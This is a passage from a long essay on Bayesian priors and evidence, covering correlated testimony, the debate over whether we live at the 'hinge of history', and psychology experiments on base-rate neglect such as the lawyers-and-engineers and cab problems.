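Independent reports raise the odds of a claim much more slowly when witnesses' errors all favour that claim. If every mistaken witness names ticket 483,201, each independent report has a likelihood ratio of only 99. One report leaves the odds at about 1 to 10,000, two raise them to about 1 to 100, three bring them to roughly even, and a fourth raises them to about 96 to 1. So even a claim that attracts false reports can become probable on testimony alone, provided that the witnesses make their errors independently.

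Several reports of an extraordinary event often share one source of error. Three people who attend the same séance may all say they heard the dead speak, but one hidden loudspeaker would account for all three reports. Questioning them in separate rooms would show whether they had agreed on a story afterwards, but it wouldn't reveal the loudspeaker. A recording from a microphone inside the cabinet might, because a trick that fools an audience is unlikely to affect the recording in the same way.

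Repeated successes by one person raise the same problem. Xu suggested that traders could easily find enough evidence to conclude that they are in the top 1%, and that they would need a likelihood ratio of 200 to be 50% sure. (A ratio of 99 is enough, since the prior odds are 1 to 99.) When a reader proposed a year of excellent returns as evidence, Satvik Beri, who works in data science, replied that markets stay in one pattern for long periods, so a strategy that suits the current pattern can succeed month after month and then stop working. He added that five years of a hedge fund's results are almost useless for predicting the sixth. Twelve good months may therefore all result from the same lucky fit between a strategy and a market, in which case they don't count as twelve independent pieces of evidence.

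Beri thought that people become overconfident when they add up many small pieces of evidence and ignore the correlations between them, and underconfident when they round a very large likelihood ratio down to something that sounds reasonable. Both mistakes are easy to make about testimony. A listener may count forty reports of a ghost in the same old house as forty independent reasons to believe in it, then treat a stranger's statement of his own name as weak evidence because it is only one person's word.

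Scientific replication is a deliberate attempt to obtain independent witnesses. Yudkowsky valued it far more than peer review, and he required three replications before he would consider believing in the rebellious coffee. A commenter on *Some Claims Are Just Too Extraordinary* replied that we would then need to know how a field carries out, rewards and interprets replication attempts, because the field might only claim to value them.

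## A disputed prior: whether we live at the most influential time in history

Nobody can test a claim about history as a whole by replication, since there is only one history and most of it may still lie ahead. The philosopher Derek Parfit made such a claim in 2011, when he wrote that "we live during the hinge of history". He thought that if people act wisely over the next few centuries, humanity will survive its most dangerous and decisive period and could then spread through the galaxy. Parfit gave almost no argument for this. MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, tried to make the claim precise enough to test. His main objection is that the claim's prior is extremely low.

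He set that prior by counting people. His critics counted other things, or counted the same people differently, and some of their priors were more than a trillion times higher.

### What "influential" means here

MacAskill describes two views that could lead someone to agree with Parfit. According to the Time of Perils view, we have the power to destroy ourselves but not yet the wisdom to use it safely, so the risk of extinction is unusually high now and will fall later. The name "Time of Perils" comes from Carl Sagan. According to the Value Lock-In view, people will soon invent something that allows whoever controls it to fix their values for the rest of history. The usual candidate is an AI far more intelligent than any human. MacAskill associates this view mainly with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and with Eliezer Yudkowsky.

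He measures how influential a time is by how much good a person living then can expect to do by spending a unit of resources directly instead of investing it. He chose this definition because he wanted to know whether philanthropists should give now or later. At a real return of 5% a year, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so someone who cares about the distant future has a strong reason to wait unless today's opportunities are unusually good.

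Influence in this sense depends on knowledge as well as opportunity. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed the course of history but had no way of knowing it would not count as influential.

MacAskill tests the claim that we are "among the very most influential people ever", out of an astronomical number of people who will ever live. He suggests reading "among the very most influential" as "among the million most influential". The part about the astronomical number of people matters a great deal.

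### A prior from counting people

MacAskill gets his prior from the self-sampling assumption, which Bostrom named. It says that, before considering any evidence about who you are, you should think yourself equally likely to be any of the people who ever live. If there are n people, your prior for being among the m who rank highest on some trait is m/n. For example, Scotland has about 5.4 million people, so a Scot who has no evidence about how funny they are should assign a probability of 1 in 54,000 to being one of the 100 funniest people in Scotland.

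The Earth should remain habitable for about a billion years. With a billion people in each century, that makes 10¹⁶ people in total. If our descendants settled 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way at the same density, there would be about 10²⁴ people, or a trillion trillion. The prior for being among the million most influential people is 10⁶/10²⁴, or one in a million trillion. If only 100 trillion people are still to come, the prior is one in 100 million.

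Suppose we take the higher of these priors and ask what it would take to make the claim 10% probable. The odds have to rise from 1 to 100 million to 1 to 9, which requires a Bayes factor of about 11 million. MacAskill rounds this to 10 million. (In a footnote he mistakenly defines the Bayes factor as the posterior odds, but his arithmetic uses the correct quantity.)

For comparison, he puts the Bayes factor from a randomised trial with p = 0.05 at around 3. In 2020 he wrote that the case for either view consisted of informal arguments that were not based on data or well-understood mechanisms, and that few outside critics had examined them closely. He could not see why such arguments should get three million times as much weight as a decent clinical trial.

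MacAskill thought the claim was fishy as well as unlikely, because people who reason badly about history would be quite likely to conclude that their own time was special. We notice what is happening around us more easily than what happened in 1300 or what might happen in 2900. People who want the world to take extinction more seriously also have a motive to overstate the danger. MacAskill quotes Li Si, who more than two thousand years ago urged the ruler of the Chinese state of Qin to conquer its rivals, and called the opportunity "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

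MacAskill put a number on this problem in an earlier version of the argument, a 2019 blog post titled *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* If people at the most influential time would certainly have impressive evidence of it, and people in just one of the last hundred centuries had equally impressive evidence but were wrong, the Bayes factor is 100. He thought one in a hundred was conservative, given the rise of the major religions, the Reformation, the Industrial Revolution and two world wars. If ten centuries in a hundred looked that important to the people in them, the factor falls to 10.

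### How informal evidence can be strong

Yet MacAskill himself was much less skeptical than these numbers suggest. In a footnote to the 2019 post, he put the probability that this is the most influential century between 0.1% and 1%, while calling the range "very made-up and very unstable". Greg Lewis, one of his critics, pointed out how far this is from a prior of one in 100 million. Getting from that prior to even 0.1% takes a Bayes factor of about 100,000. If informal considerations can justify a factor that large, further arguments about particular dangers might justify another factor of about 100, which would bring the probability to 10%.

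MacAskill replied that a few general facts about our time did justify a very large update: we live early in history, on a single planet, and during very fast economic growth. He considers growth the strongest of these. If the economy grew by just 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10¹⁹ times its present output for every atom in the galaxy, so growth like today's can't last long.

A rough calculation shows how strong this evidence is. Suppose humanity lasts for ten million centuries and only a hundred of them have growth this fast. A randomly chosen century then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being one of those. Suppose also that the most influential century has a 10% chance of being a fast-growing one, perhaps because dangerous inventions arrive sooner when technology moves quickly. Our century's fast growth then has a likelihood ratio of 10% divided by 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000.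 This raises a prior of one in ten million to about one in a thousand, the bottom of MacAskill's range.

This estimate doesn't come from an experiment, and the 10% is a guess, but reducing it to 1% still leaves a likelihood ratio of 1,000. MacAskill's comparison with a clinical trial therefore seems misleading. The trial's result is weak evidence because chance produces such results fairly often, whereas very few centuries could have growth like ours. His point about false alarms still limits how much we should trust a general impression that our time is momentous, but economic growth is more than an impression. As he says, though, growth can't show that this century is more influential than the next few dozen.

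Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, found another case of informal evidence overcoming a very low prior, this time in MacAskill's own chapter. MacAskill's second argument doesn't depend on priors. He argues that an educated European in 1600, who believed that witches could summon storms and had no idea how to protect humanity from an asteroid, would have done better to pass money on to us than to spend it on shaping the distant future. Influence has grown along with knowledge, so we should probably pass our money on too. Mogensen replies that this argument makes us more influential than nearly all of the roughly 100 billion people who came before us. By the self-sampling assumption, the prior for being among the top million of them is at most 1 in 100,000, and MacAskill overcomes it with a short comparison of science and morals then and now.

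### The average of 1/N

Mogensen objects mainly to the wording of the claim. For Parfit, the hinge of history is a time when our survival is in doubt. In MacAskill's version, we are highly influential *and* an astronomical number of people will follow us. If we knew MacAskill's version was true, we would know that humanity was going to survive, and preventing its extinction would not be urgent.

One could repair this by saying only that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical, but that changes the prior. Someone who thinks humanity may well die out soon can accept this claim, because a small chance of a vast population is enough to make the average vast.

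Let N be the number of people alive from now on, in millions. If we knew that N was some number n, the prior for being among the million most influential would be 1/n. Since we don't know N, we take each possible value, multiply 1/n by the probability of that value, and add up the results:

P(we are among the top million) = Σ P(N = n) × 1/n = E(1/N)

Here Σ means the sum over all possible values, and E means the average weighted by their probabilities. Dividing 1 by the average population gives 1/E(N), which is a different number.

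Suppose there is a 10% chance that N = 1 and a 90% chance that N = 1,000,000. The average population is 900,000.1 million, so 1/E(N) is about 1 in 900,000. The correct prior is

E(1/N) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.1000009

which is about 10%. Large populations dominate the average of N, while small ones dominate the average of 1/N. In a more realistic example, Mogensen supposes a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people then alive are the last. That alone makes the prior at least 1 in 77,000, about thirteen trillion times higher than one in a million trillion.

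MacAskill had made this mistake in his blog post. He gave civilisation a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, calculated that its expected future was at least a million centuries, and set the prior for this century at one in a million. In March 2020 he added a correction, saying that the prior is 1/n *if* civilisation lasts n centuries, and that the claim worth discussing is that we live in the most influential century and also have an enormous future.

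In the example with N, the prior for that combined claim is 0.9 × 1/1,000,000, which is still about one in a million. Nearly all of Mogensen's 10% comes from the case in which only a million people remain, where everyone is among the million most influential by default. So MacAskill and Mogensen can both be right, because they assign priors to different claims.

Neither number seems to measure quite what a person worried about extinction wants to know. If there is a 10% risk of extinction now and people can reduce it, that risk exists whether or not humanity survives. The people who survive it may have been extremely influential, but counting people across the long future gives them no higher probability of being influential than anyone living a million years later. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such risks are as high as many writers claim, but that is a dispute about evidence,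 which counting future people can't settle.

### Whether influence comes early

Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, thought that MacAskill's argument depended mostly on his prior, and that this prior was the wrong one to use. Extinction and a permanent lock-in of values can each happen only once, so if either happens early, it can't happen later. Suppose that each century has a 1% chance of such an event if it has not already happened. The probability that it happens in the first century is 1%, but the probability that it happens in the hundredth is only 0.37%.

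Nobody knows the real chance per century, so Ord suggested Laplace's rule of succession. Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, apparently without such an event, which gives a probability of 1 in 2,002 for this one. Ord prefers a variant named after Harold Jeffreys, which gives more weight to chances close to 0 or 1 and halves the result to 1 in 4,002. He also thought it better to measure history in people than in years. By his estimate, about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive today, so the probability rises to about 5%, or 2.5% with his preferred variant. Fairly modest evidence could raise either figure above 10%.

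MacAskill made several objections. He found it suspicious that a claim that had seemed extraordinary suddenly needed hardly any evidence. Under the same rule, the first person ever to live would also have to give herself a 50% chance of being the strongest person in history, even if she knew that billions of people would follow. With exactly three people, the probabilities that the first, second and third are the most influential would be 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12. These add up to 3/4, although one of the three has to be the most influential. The answer also depends on whether we start counting from the first mammals, the first humans or the Industrial Revolution.

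Ord replied that he would use the rule where one event rules out later ones, but not for strength, or for any superlative where the total population is known. Another participant illustrated the difference with the name Steve. The first year anybody was called Steve probably came fairly early in the history of names, but there is no similar reason to expect the year with the most Steves to be early.

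Most of the disagreement seems to arise because Ord and MacAskill are considering different claims. Ord's 5% is a prior for a decisive event happening this century, while MacAskill's claim is about who can do the most good. A decisive event would make it much more likely that people living at the time were highly influential, but they might not know how to affect it.

Ord's prior also has a serious weakness, which he acknowledged. Before any centuries have passed, Laplace's rule gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance that the event won't happen in the first 2,000 centuries. Someone using the rule at the origin of our species would have been almost certain that the decisive moment would be over by now. Ord did not think this ruled out his approach, but it is at least a reason to expect decisive events to be rarer than the rule suggests.

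Ord thinks MacAskill's prior proves too much, because it implies that there is almost no chance of extinction or lock-in this century. Lewis thought someone could have used the same reasoning to dismiss the danger of nuclear winter before any scientist had studied it, just by estimating how many people might live in the future.

Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety, worked out what the blog post's original assumptions implied about extinction risk. If civilisation has a 0.01% chance of surviving for ten billion centuries, and every century is equally dangerous, the chance of extinction in each is about one in a billion. If the risk varies instead, at most about 9,200 of those centuries could have a risk as high as 0.1%. Shlegeris thought we knew more about present dangers, such as nuclear war, than about the next trillion years, so it made more sense to conclude that humanity probably won't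 last that long. He later accepted that MacAskill's correction resolved this objection, because the corrected prior no longer assumes any particular chance of survival.

His other objection, that the surprising thing is how early we live and that being influential too adds little surprise, still applies. If a trillion trillion people will ever live, the prior for being among the first 100 billion is one in ten trillion. Suppose the most influential century is one of the early ones, and about a tenth of the people who have lived so far are alive today. Being in that century is then only about ten times as surprising as being early. Anyone who finds such a coincidence incredible should doubt that we are early, and conclude that humanity has a short future or that we are living in a simulation.

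MacAskill agreed that living early should raise the probability a great deal, but he thought it strange to put nearly all the weight on a short future. We might also not be the most influential people because we can do little about the dangers we face, because we know too little, or because our values are wrong. In his chapter he also considers the simpler argument that earlier people have more influence because more people come after them. He calls this true but unimportant, since the first person has only twice as many people after her as the median person does. His reply is correct if influence depends only on how many people come later, but it doesn't address Ord's point that some events can happen only once.

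### Whether every view is wild

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, accepted in 2021 that it sounds wild to say that this century could determine the future of the galaxy, but he argued that every alternative is wild too. If humanity spreads through the galaxy, but only after another 100,000 years, we are still at the very beginning of a timeline of billions of years. If humanity never does, then either something will destroy us or hold us back permanently, or there is some barrier that no civilisation can cross, and it would be surprising to be confident of any of these.

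All the options sound absurd, so we can't reject the claim that we live at the most influential time in history just because it sounds absurd. This is also a reason not to treat "nothing special is happening" as the safe default.

But it doesn't make the options equally probable or remove the fishiness. Karnofsky's argument shows that we probably live at an unusual time, whereas MacAskill worries that people who know this will exaggerate how much they can do about it. Li Si lived even earlier in human history than we do, but that would not have been a good reason for him to think that conquering six neighbouring states was the one moment in 10,000 ages. To reduce MacAskill's worry, we would need evidence that people who wrongly believe they live at the hinge of history usually lack, such as a measured risk from a particular technology and a tested way of lowering it.

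### How the wording changes the prior

Every prior in the following table comes from a rule that looks neutral because it treats all people, or all centuries, alike.

| Claim | What is counted | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| We are among the million most influential people | A trillion trillion people | 1 in a million trillion |
| The same | 100 trillion people | 1 in 100 million |
| This is the most influential century | A million centuries | 1 in a million |
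| A decisive, once-only event happens this century | 2,000 past centuries without one | 1 in 2,002 |
| The same | People instead of centuries | 1 in 20 |
| This is the most influential of the next ten centuries | Ten centuries | 1 in 10 |

People could use the phrase "the hinge of history" for any of these claims. The first and third sound especially similar, but one can be true of our time while the other is false of nearly everyone alive. Even if this is the most influential century and the million most influential people are all alive today, a person chosen at random from the world's eight billion has only a 1 in 8,000 chance of being one of them.

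Even for a single claim, the prior also depends on the choice of unit. Ord's prior rises a hundredfold when he counts people instead of centuries. This is another instance of the reference class problem, and it resembles the earlier example of the square's length and area. In both cases, a prior that is uniform over one quantity is not uniform over the other.

We can narrow the options by asking which claim would change what somebody does. MacAskill considers a version of his claim that covers only the next 1,000 years, since a philanthropist may not be able to pass money on for longer than that. He still thinks it unlikely that we are among the most influential people of that period. But if the philanthropist compares this century with the nine that follow, counting centuries gives a prior of 1 in 10, and she doesn't need extraordinary evidence to conclude that now is the best time to spend.

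In *When and What Is the “Hinge of History”?*, Roussos, Adler and colleagues (2025) examined six definitions of the hinge from philosophers, futurists and activists, and proposed a seventh based on decision theory. They asked whether each definition gave human agency a central place, was relevant to decisions, and had implications for the use of resources. None of the seven fully met all three criteria. They conclude that people can justify strong action against present dangers without showing that this is the most critical moment in history, and they recommend looking at specific risks and decisions instead. For example, a government deciding whether to stockpile vaccines needs to know how likely a pandemic is and how many lives the vaccines would save, and it can estimate both without knowing how many people will live in the next billion years.

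## How people use base rates in experiments

MacAskill's critics could dispute his prior because of the reference class problem. A psychologist can avoid most of that difficulty by telling participants the base rate and how reliable the evidence is. The psychologist can then compare their answers with the one Bayes' rule gives.

In the best-known experiments on base rates, most people gave the base rate far less weight than Bayes' rule requires, an error psychologists call base-rate neglect. Later experiments showed that this error depends heavily on how the problem is set up, and that people sometimes give the base rate too much weight.

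### Lawyers and engineers

In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky told 85 people that a panel had interviewed 30 engineers and 70 lawyers and written a short description of each. Another 86 people were told that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random, and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer. One description was of Jack, a careful, conservative man of 45 who took no interest in politics and liked carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

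Nobody knows how much more common Jack's traits are among engineers than among lawyers, but the experiment doesn't depend on it. Whatever the likelihood ratio of a description is, it is the same for both groups, so their posterior odds should differ by exactly as much as their prior odds:

(70/30) / (30/70) = 5.44

If the first group gives a man a 50% chance of being an engineer, the second group should give him about 84%. The actual averages over the five descriptions were 50% in the first group and 55% in the second.

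People did use the base rate when they had no other information. When asked about a man they knew nothing about, they correctly answered 30% in the first group and 70% in the second. They were also told about Dick, a married man of 30 with high ability whose colleagues liked him. Kahneman and Tversky had written this description to fit both professions equally well, so the answers should have stayed at 30% and 70%. Instead, the median answer was 50% in both groups.

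Their explanation was the representativeness heuristic, in which people judge how likely someone is to belong to a group by how much he resembles its typical member. This ignores the size of the group. Kahneman, Slovic and Tversky explain in *Judgment under Uncertainty* that knowing how many farmers and librarians there are doesn't change how closely a man resembles either.

A separate experiment tested this explanation more directly. It used a description of Tom W., an orderly, rather uncreative student with a taste for corny puns. One group ranked nine fields of graduate study by how closely Tom resembled their typical student, and 114 psychology graduate students ranked them by how likely he was to be studying each one. The two average rankings had a correlation of 0.97, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Over 95% of the psychology students thought Tom was more likely to be studying computer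 science than humanities or education, although a third group had estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students. The description was based on personality tests, yet the psychology students expected predictions from such tests to be right only 23% of the time.

People may neglect even extreme base rates. *Exploring Logical Intuition in Base-Rate Problems Using the Instructional Manipulation Paradigm* gives the example of Jo, chosen at random from 995 nurses and five doctors. Jo lives in a luxury villa, speaks well and cares a lot about career development. People tend to say that Jo is a doctor, but that is the more probable answer only if the description fits doctors more than 199 times as often as it fits nurses.

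### The cab problem

In the cab problem, participants estimate the probability that a cab was blue. The cab hit someone at night and drove off. In this city, 85% of the cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness says that the cab was blue. The court tests the witness under similar conditions and finds that he identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time.

The prior odds on blue are 15 to 85. The witness says "blue" 80% of the time if the cab was blue and 20% of the time if it was green, so his report has a likelihood ratio of 4. Then

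posterior odds = (15/85) × (80/20) = 12/17

and the probability is 12/29, or about 41%. In 1,000 accidents like this, we would expect 150 blue cabs and 850 green ones. The witness would correctly call 120 of the blue cabs blue, but he would also call 170 of the green ones blue. The cab is therefore more likely to be green, even though a fairly reliable witness says it was blue.

This calculation assumes that each company's share of such accidents matches its share of the cabs. *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1977) points out that if most of the cabs in that part of town were blue, it would make sense to use the local figure instead.

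Bar-Hillel gave about 50 people a version of the problem with the colours swapped. Most participants in her research were applicants to the Hebrew University who answered her questions as part of their entrance exams, so they had good reason to try. The median answer was 80%, and 36% of people gave exactly that. Only about 10% came close to 41%. Changing the order of the information made little difference, as did changing the base rate to 60% or 50%.

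### Which base rates seem relevant

Bar-Hillel thought representativeness could not be the whole explanation, because the cab problem doesn't require people to judge how much anything resembles a stereotype. She suggested that people rank information by how relevant it seems to the case, and combine two pieces only if they seem equally relevant. A witness who saw the cab seems more relevant than a statistic about the city.

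She found that people could combine information from two witnesses. When a witness who was right 80% of the time said the cab was green, and another who was right 70% of the time said it was blue, 14 out of 27 people put the probability of green at 55%, halfway between the 80% implied by the first witness and the 30% implied by the second.

When both witnesses said "green", 24 out of 29 people answered 75%, again halfway between the two witnesses' reliabilities. But the likelihood ratios of independent witnesses multiply, so without the base rate these two would justify an answer of about 90%. Because only 15% of the cabs in this version are green, the correct answer is about 62%.

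Bar-Hillel then tried to make the base rate seem more relevant. In one problem, a pumping station had two motors, and motor A had caused 85% of past breakdowns. After a new breakdown, a device that was right four times out of five pointed to motor B. The numbers are the same as in the cab problem, so the probability that B was at fault is again 41%. The median answer was 40%. She argued that people saw the 85% as a fact about motor A, which was evidently in worse condition, not just a statistic.

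This didn't work every time. In four other problems with the same structure, the median answers ranged from 38% to 75%. *Cognitive biases as Bayesian probability weighting in context* (Kopp, 2025) reports a 1988 experiment that found no benefit. Kopp gave 48 people several versions of the cab problem with slightly different numbers, for which the correct answers averaged 38%. The average response was 60% when the base rate described each company's share of the city's cabs, and 65% when it described each company's share of drivers involved in hit-and-run accidents, which should have seemed more relevant.

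*The base rate fallacy reconsidered* (Koehler, 1996), a review of the research, argued that psychologists had exaggerated how much people neglect base rates. Koehler concluded that people almost always use base rates to some extent, and use them more when they learn them from experience or when the base rates are more informative than the other evidence. Kahneman and Tversky's own results fit this conclusion, since the difference between 50% and 55% was small but statistically significant.

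Koehler also questioned whether Bayes' rule gives a clear answer in many of these experiments, because people may not share the experimenter's assumptions. For example, 30% is the right answer for Dick only if someone really drew his description at random. *Presentation and Content* (Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank, 1988) had already identified random sampling as crucial to whether people see the problem as one of revising a probability.

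*Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996), a commentary on Koehler's review, calls his critique persuasive but possibly overstated. That seems fair. People in the lawyers and engineers experiment did not ignore the base rate completely, but their estimates shifted by only five points when a description rated at 50% called for a shift of 34.

### Counts instead of percentages

Some of the difficulty comes from the arithmetic. Suppose 1% of women who go for routine breast screening at age 40 have cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of those without it. A woman with a positive result then has a 7.8% chance of having cancer, but 95 out of 100 physicians in an earlier study thought the chance was 70% to 80%.

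The same problem is easier to solve when stated in natural frequencies, which are counts of cases that preserve the base rate. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 95 also test positive. So 103 women test positive, and 8 of them have cancer. The earlier table of Homer's late arrivals uses the same format.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, gave 15 problems of this kind, including the cab problem, to 60 students in Salzburg. They counted an answer as correct only if the student's written working also showed correct reasoning. By this standard, 16% of answers were correct when the problems used percentages and 46% when they used natural frequencies. A shorter version of the problems raised these figures to 28% and 50%. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) found that physicians also got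 46% right with natural frequencies.

Later results were less impressive. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a meta-analysis in which only 24% of people solved Bayesian problems with natural frequencies, compared with 4% with percentages. *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009) reports that, among 342 college students, natural frequencies mainly helped those who were already good with numbers.

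Natural frequencies help partly because people don't need to think about the base rate when they use them. The numbers 8 and 95 already reflect how rare the disease is, so comparing them is enough. Better answers in this format therefore don't show that people have learned to take priors into account. The method is also hard to apply to extraordinary claims, because nobody has a count of true and false reports of telepathy.

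People can use the base rate and still get the answer wrong. The most common mistake Gigerenzer and Hoffrage found was to multiply the base rate by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. In the cab problem this gives 15% × 80%, or 12%, which is too low. People who make this mistake forget to compare the true reports with the false ones.

### Taking the middle

Bar-Hillel's participants averaged the two witnesses. Loibl and Leuders, in *Take the Middle*, asked how well people would do if they averaged the prior and the evidence in the same way. A person using this strategy averages each hypothesis's prior with the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then chooses the hypothesis with the highest average.

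In the cab problem, blue scores (15 + 80)/2 = 47.5 and green scores (85 + 20)/2 = 52.5, so the strategy correctly favours green. This isn't a coincidence. Suppose a claim has prior p, and the evidence has probability q if the claim is true and 1 − q if it is false. Bayes' rule favours the claim when

pq > (1 − p)(1 − q)

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives 1 − p − q + pq, and cancelling pq leaves p + q > 1. Averaging favours the claim under the same condition, so with two hypotheses and a witness who is equally reliable about both, the two methods always favour the same hypothesis.

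Loibl and Leuders tested the strategy in a computer simulation that also included less symmetrical evidence. With two hypotheses, averaging disagreed with Bayes' rule only when the correct answer was close to 50%, where a mistake matters least. It did far better than using only the prior or only the evidence. They had in mind a teacher who must quickly decide which misconception led a student to write that 1.52 is less than 1.4, though they had no data on whether teachers average. *Fundamentally Flawed, or Fast and Frugal?* describes other simple strategies that can match more elaborate statistical methods.

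Averaging works much worse for very small priors. If only one cab in a million were blue, averaging would still give green the higher score, but blue would score 40%. The correct probability of blue is about four in a million, so anyone who treated the score as a probability would be wrong by a factor of 100,000.

With three hypotheses, even the choice of winner can be wrong. Loibl and Leuders found that averaging fails when the evidence favours a hypothesis with a very low prior and two other hypotheses share nearly all the rest. Here is an example with invented numbers:

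| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of the evidence | Average | Correct posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraordinary claim | 1 in a million | 80% | 40% | 4 in a million |
| First ordinary explanation | about 50% | 20% | 35% | about 50% |
| Second ordinary explanation | about 50% | 20% | 35% | about 50% |

The extraordinary claim comes out ahead because its two rival explanations split the prior between them. Such claims often have several rivals. People who report telepathy, for example, could be mistaken, lying or lucky. Someone who averages could end up believing in telepathy because the report has so many ordinary explanations.

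Averaging can also make people too skeptical. Suppose a claim has a prior of one in a million, and the evidence would appear 90% of the time if the claim were true but only one time in a billion if it were false. By Bayes' rule, the odds are now 900 to 1 in favour of the claim. Averaging gives the claim 45% and its denial 50%, so someone who averages would still reject the claim. The simulation did not include evidence this strong. Its probabilities for the evidence all lay between 10% and 90%, so the evidence could be at most nine times as likely in one case as in the other.

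### What newer experiments add

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) repeated the lawyers and engineers experiment in a survey of 2,058 American adults. It replicated almost all of the classic results it tested, but not the neglect of base rates in this experiment. People who were told that there were more engineers gave a higher probability that the person described was an engineer, and did so again when they answered the same question about a month later.

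This is good evidence against the claim that people ignore base rates entirely. But with about a thousand people in each group, even Kahneman and Tversky's original five-point difference would probably have been statistically significant. So the result doesn't show that people gave the base rate enough weight.

*The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* (2024) measured how much weight people give the base rate. About 12% of answers matched Bayes' rule, and about 5% ignored the base rate completely. On a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means giving it full weight, the average person scored 0.45. The problems were more varied and more abstract than the cab problem, which may be why complete neglect was much rarer than in Bar-Hillel's study.

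Partial neglect of base rates that causes only small errors in the laboratory could cause serious ones when people judge extraordinary claims. A person who gives the logarithm of the prior odds a weight of 0.45 would treat odds of 1 to 4 as if they were about 1 to 1.9, a modest error, but would treat odds of 1 to 1,000,000 as if they were about 1 to 500. None of these experiments tested priors that low, so we can't assume that people really behave this way.

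*On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) reports that participants changed their estimates by about the same number of percentage points whatever the prior was. Under Bayes' rule, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 should raise a probability of 50% by 25 points, but a probability of 1% by only about 2. Someone who always raises their estimate by 15 points would react too little in the first case and far too much in the second.

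People also differ in the errors they make. *Belief Bias Identification* (2024) estimated each participant's errors separately and found that the most common error was treating new evidence as stronger than it was. Base-rate neglect came next, and a few people gave the base rate too much weight. Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use Statistics*, found that answers to standard problems cluster around several values, and that irrelevant changes in wording can shift them. They think people focus on whichever features of a problem stand out and neglect the others, which would explain why the same person can react too much to evidence in one problem and too little in another.

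### Too much weight on the prior

Kopp's experiment shows this reversal clearly because the same 48 people also solved problems about urns. Suppose 15% of the urns are blue and 85% are green. Blue balls make up 80% of the balls in the blue urns and 20% of those in the green urns. If someone picks an urn at random and draws a blue ball from it, the probability that the urn is blue is 41%, by the same calculation as for the cab.

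Kopp varied the numbers slightly and also tested what happened when people saw three blue balls in a row, each returned to the urn before the next draw, or heard from three independent witnesses who agreed. These were the average answers when he asked for the probability of a single event:

| Evidence | Correct answer | Urns | Cabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ball or witness | 38% | 38% | 60% |
| Three balls or witnesses | 88% | 36% | 72% |

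People gave the base rate too little weight with one witness and far too much with three balls, where their average answer was no higher than after one ball. Psychologists call the second error conservatism. Asking about frequencies over many similar cases didn't remove either error. But Kopp's wording used relative frequencies, and Gigerenzer and Hoffrage had predicted that only natural frequencies would help.

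The average answer for one ball looks perfect because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Only 29% of people came within three percentage points of the correct probability. Another 35% gave roughly the base rate, and 25% gave roughly the proportion of blue balls in a blue urn.

A person can also make both errors at once. *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning* (Howe, Perfors and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier research in which people tended to underweight both the prior and the evidence, which usually pulls their answers towards 50%. Neither error is the general rule, so we can't tell from someone's low prior whether they will give it too much weight or too little.

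### Unwelcome claims

Participants in the urn experiment had no reason to care which urn it was. When people do care, they may demand more evidence for a conclusion because they dislike it, which psychologists call motivated skepticism. Motivated skepticism is easy to confuse with a low prior because both make a person hard to convince.

*Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence* (So8res, 2016), a wiki entry on Bayes' rule, describes someone who had recently argued for hiring a new employee. A senior colleague then told him that the employee wasn't getting his work done. He thought that about one in five new employees worked out badly, and that he was ten times as likely to hear such a report about a bad employee as about a good one. The odds that the employee was bad therefore rose from 1:4 to 10:4, a probability of about 71%. The claim was unpleasant for him but not extraordinary, so it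 didn't require evidence such as a videotape and signed affidavits.

To detect motivated skepticism in an experiment, researchers need to change how welcome a conclusion is without changing how probable it is. One of the classic experiments that Toubia and colleagues repeated comes close. They asked some of their American participants whether the United States should ban a German car, and others whether Germany should ban an American one. Support for a ban was higher when the car was German. This shows that people apply different standards to their own side, but it is only indirect evidence about how they weigh unwelcome facts, because participants judged what a government should do rather than whether a claim was true.

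Someone who doubts a report of telepathy can make a similar comparison by asking how much evidence they would want for an equally improbable claim that they hoped was true.

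## Whether a prior can be called a heuristic

Calling a prior a heuristic is largely correct if it means that people arrive at their priors by rules of thumb, or that they use low priors as a rule of thumb for deciding what to investigate. It is wrong, except in one extreme case, if it means that a prior is itself a rule of thumb. The description is tempting because it is hard to tell from outside whether someone who says "I have a very low prior for that" has weighed the claim carefully or stopped listening.

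### An input and a procedure

A prior is a number used in a calculation along with whatever evidence becomes available, while a heuristic is a procedure that leaves some of the evidence out. Homer's manager started with a 2% prior for alien abduction and revised that estimate each time she heard new testimony. Her rule of always blaming traffic would have given the same answer whatever the testimony.

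The 2% prior also ignores information, such as whether Homer arrived looking terrified. But the manager can still update on his expression, whereas following the rule means disregarding it.

To find out whether someone is using a prior or a heuristic, we can ask how far their judgement moves when strong evidence arrives. An experiment with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 should multiply anyone's odds by 1,000. Someone whose prior for telepathy is one in a million should then put it at about one in 1,000, which is still disbelief. Asking only whether they now believe in telepathy would therefore not distinguish them from someone who ignored the experiment.

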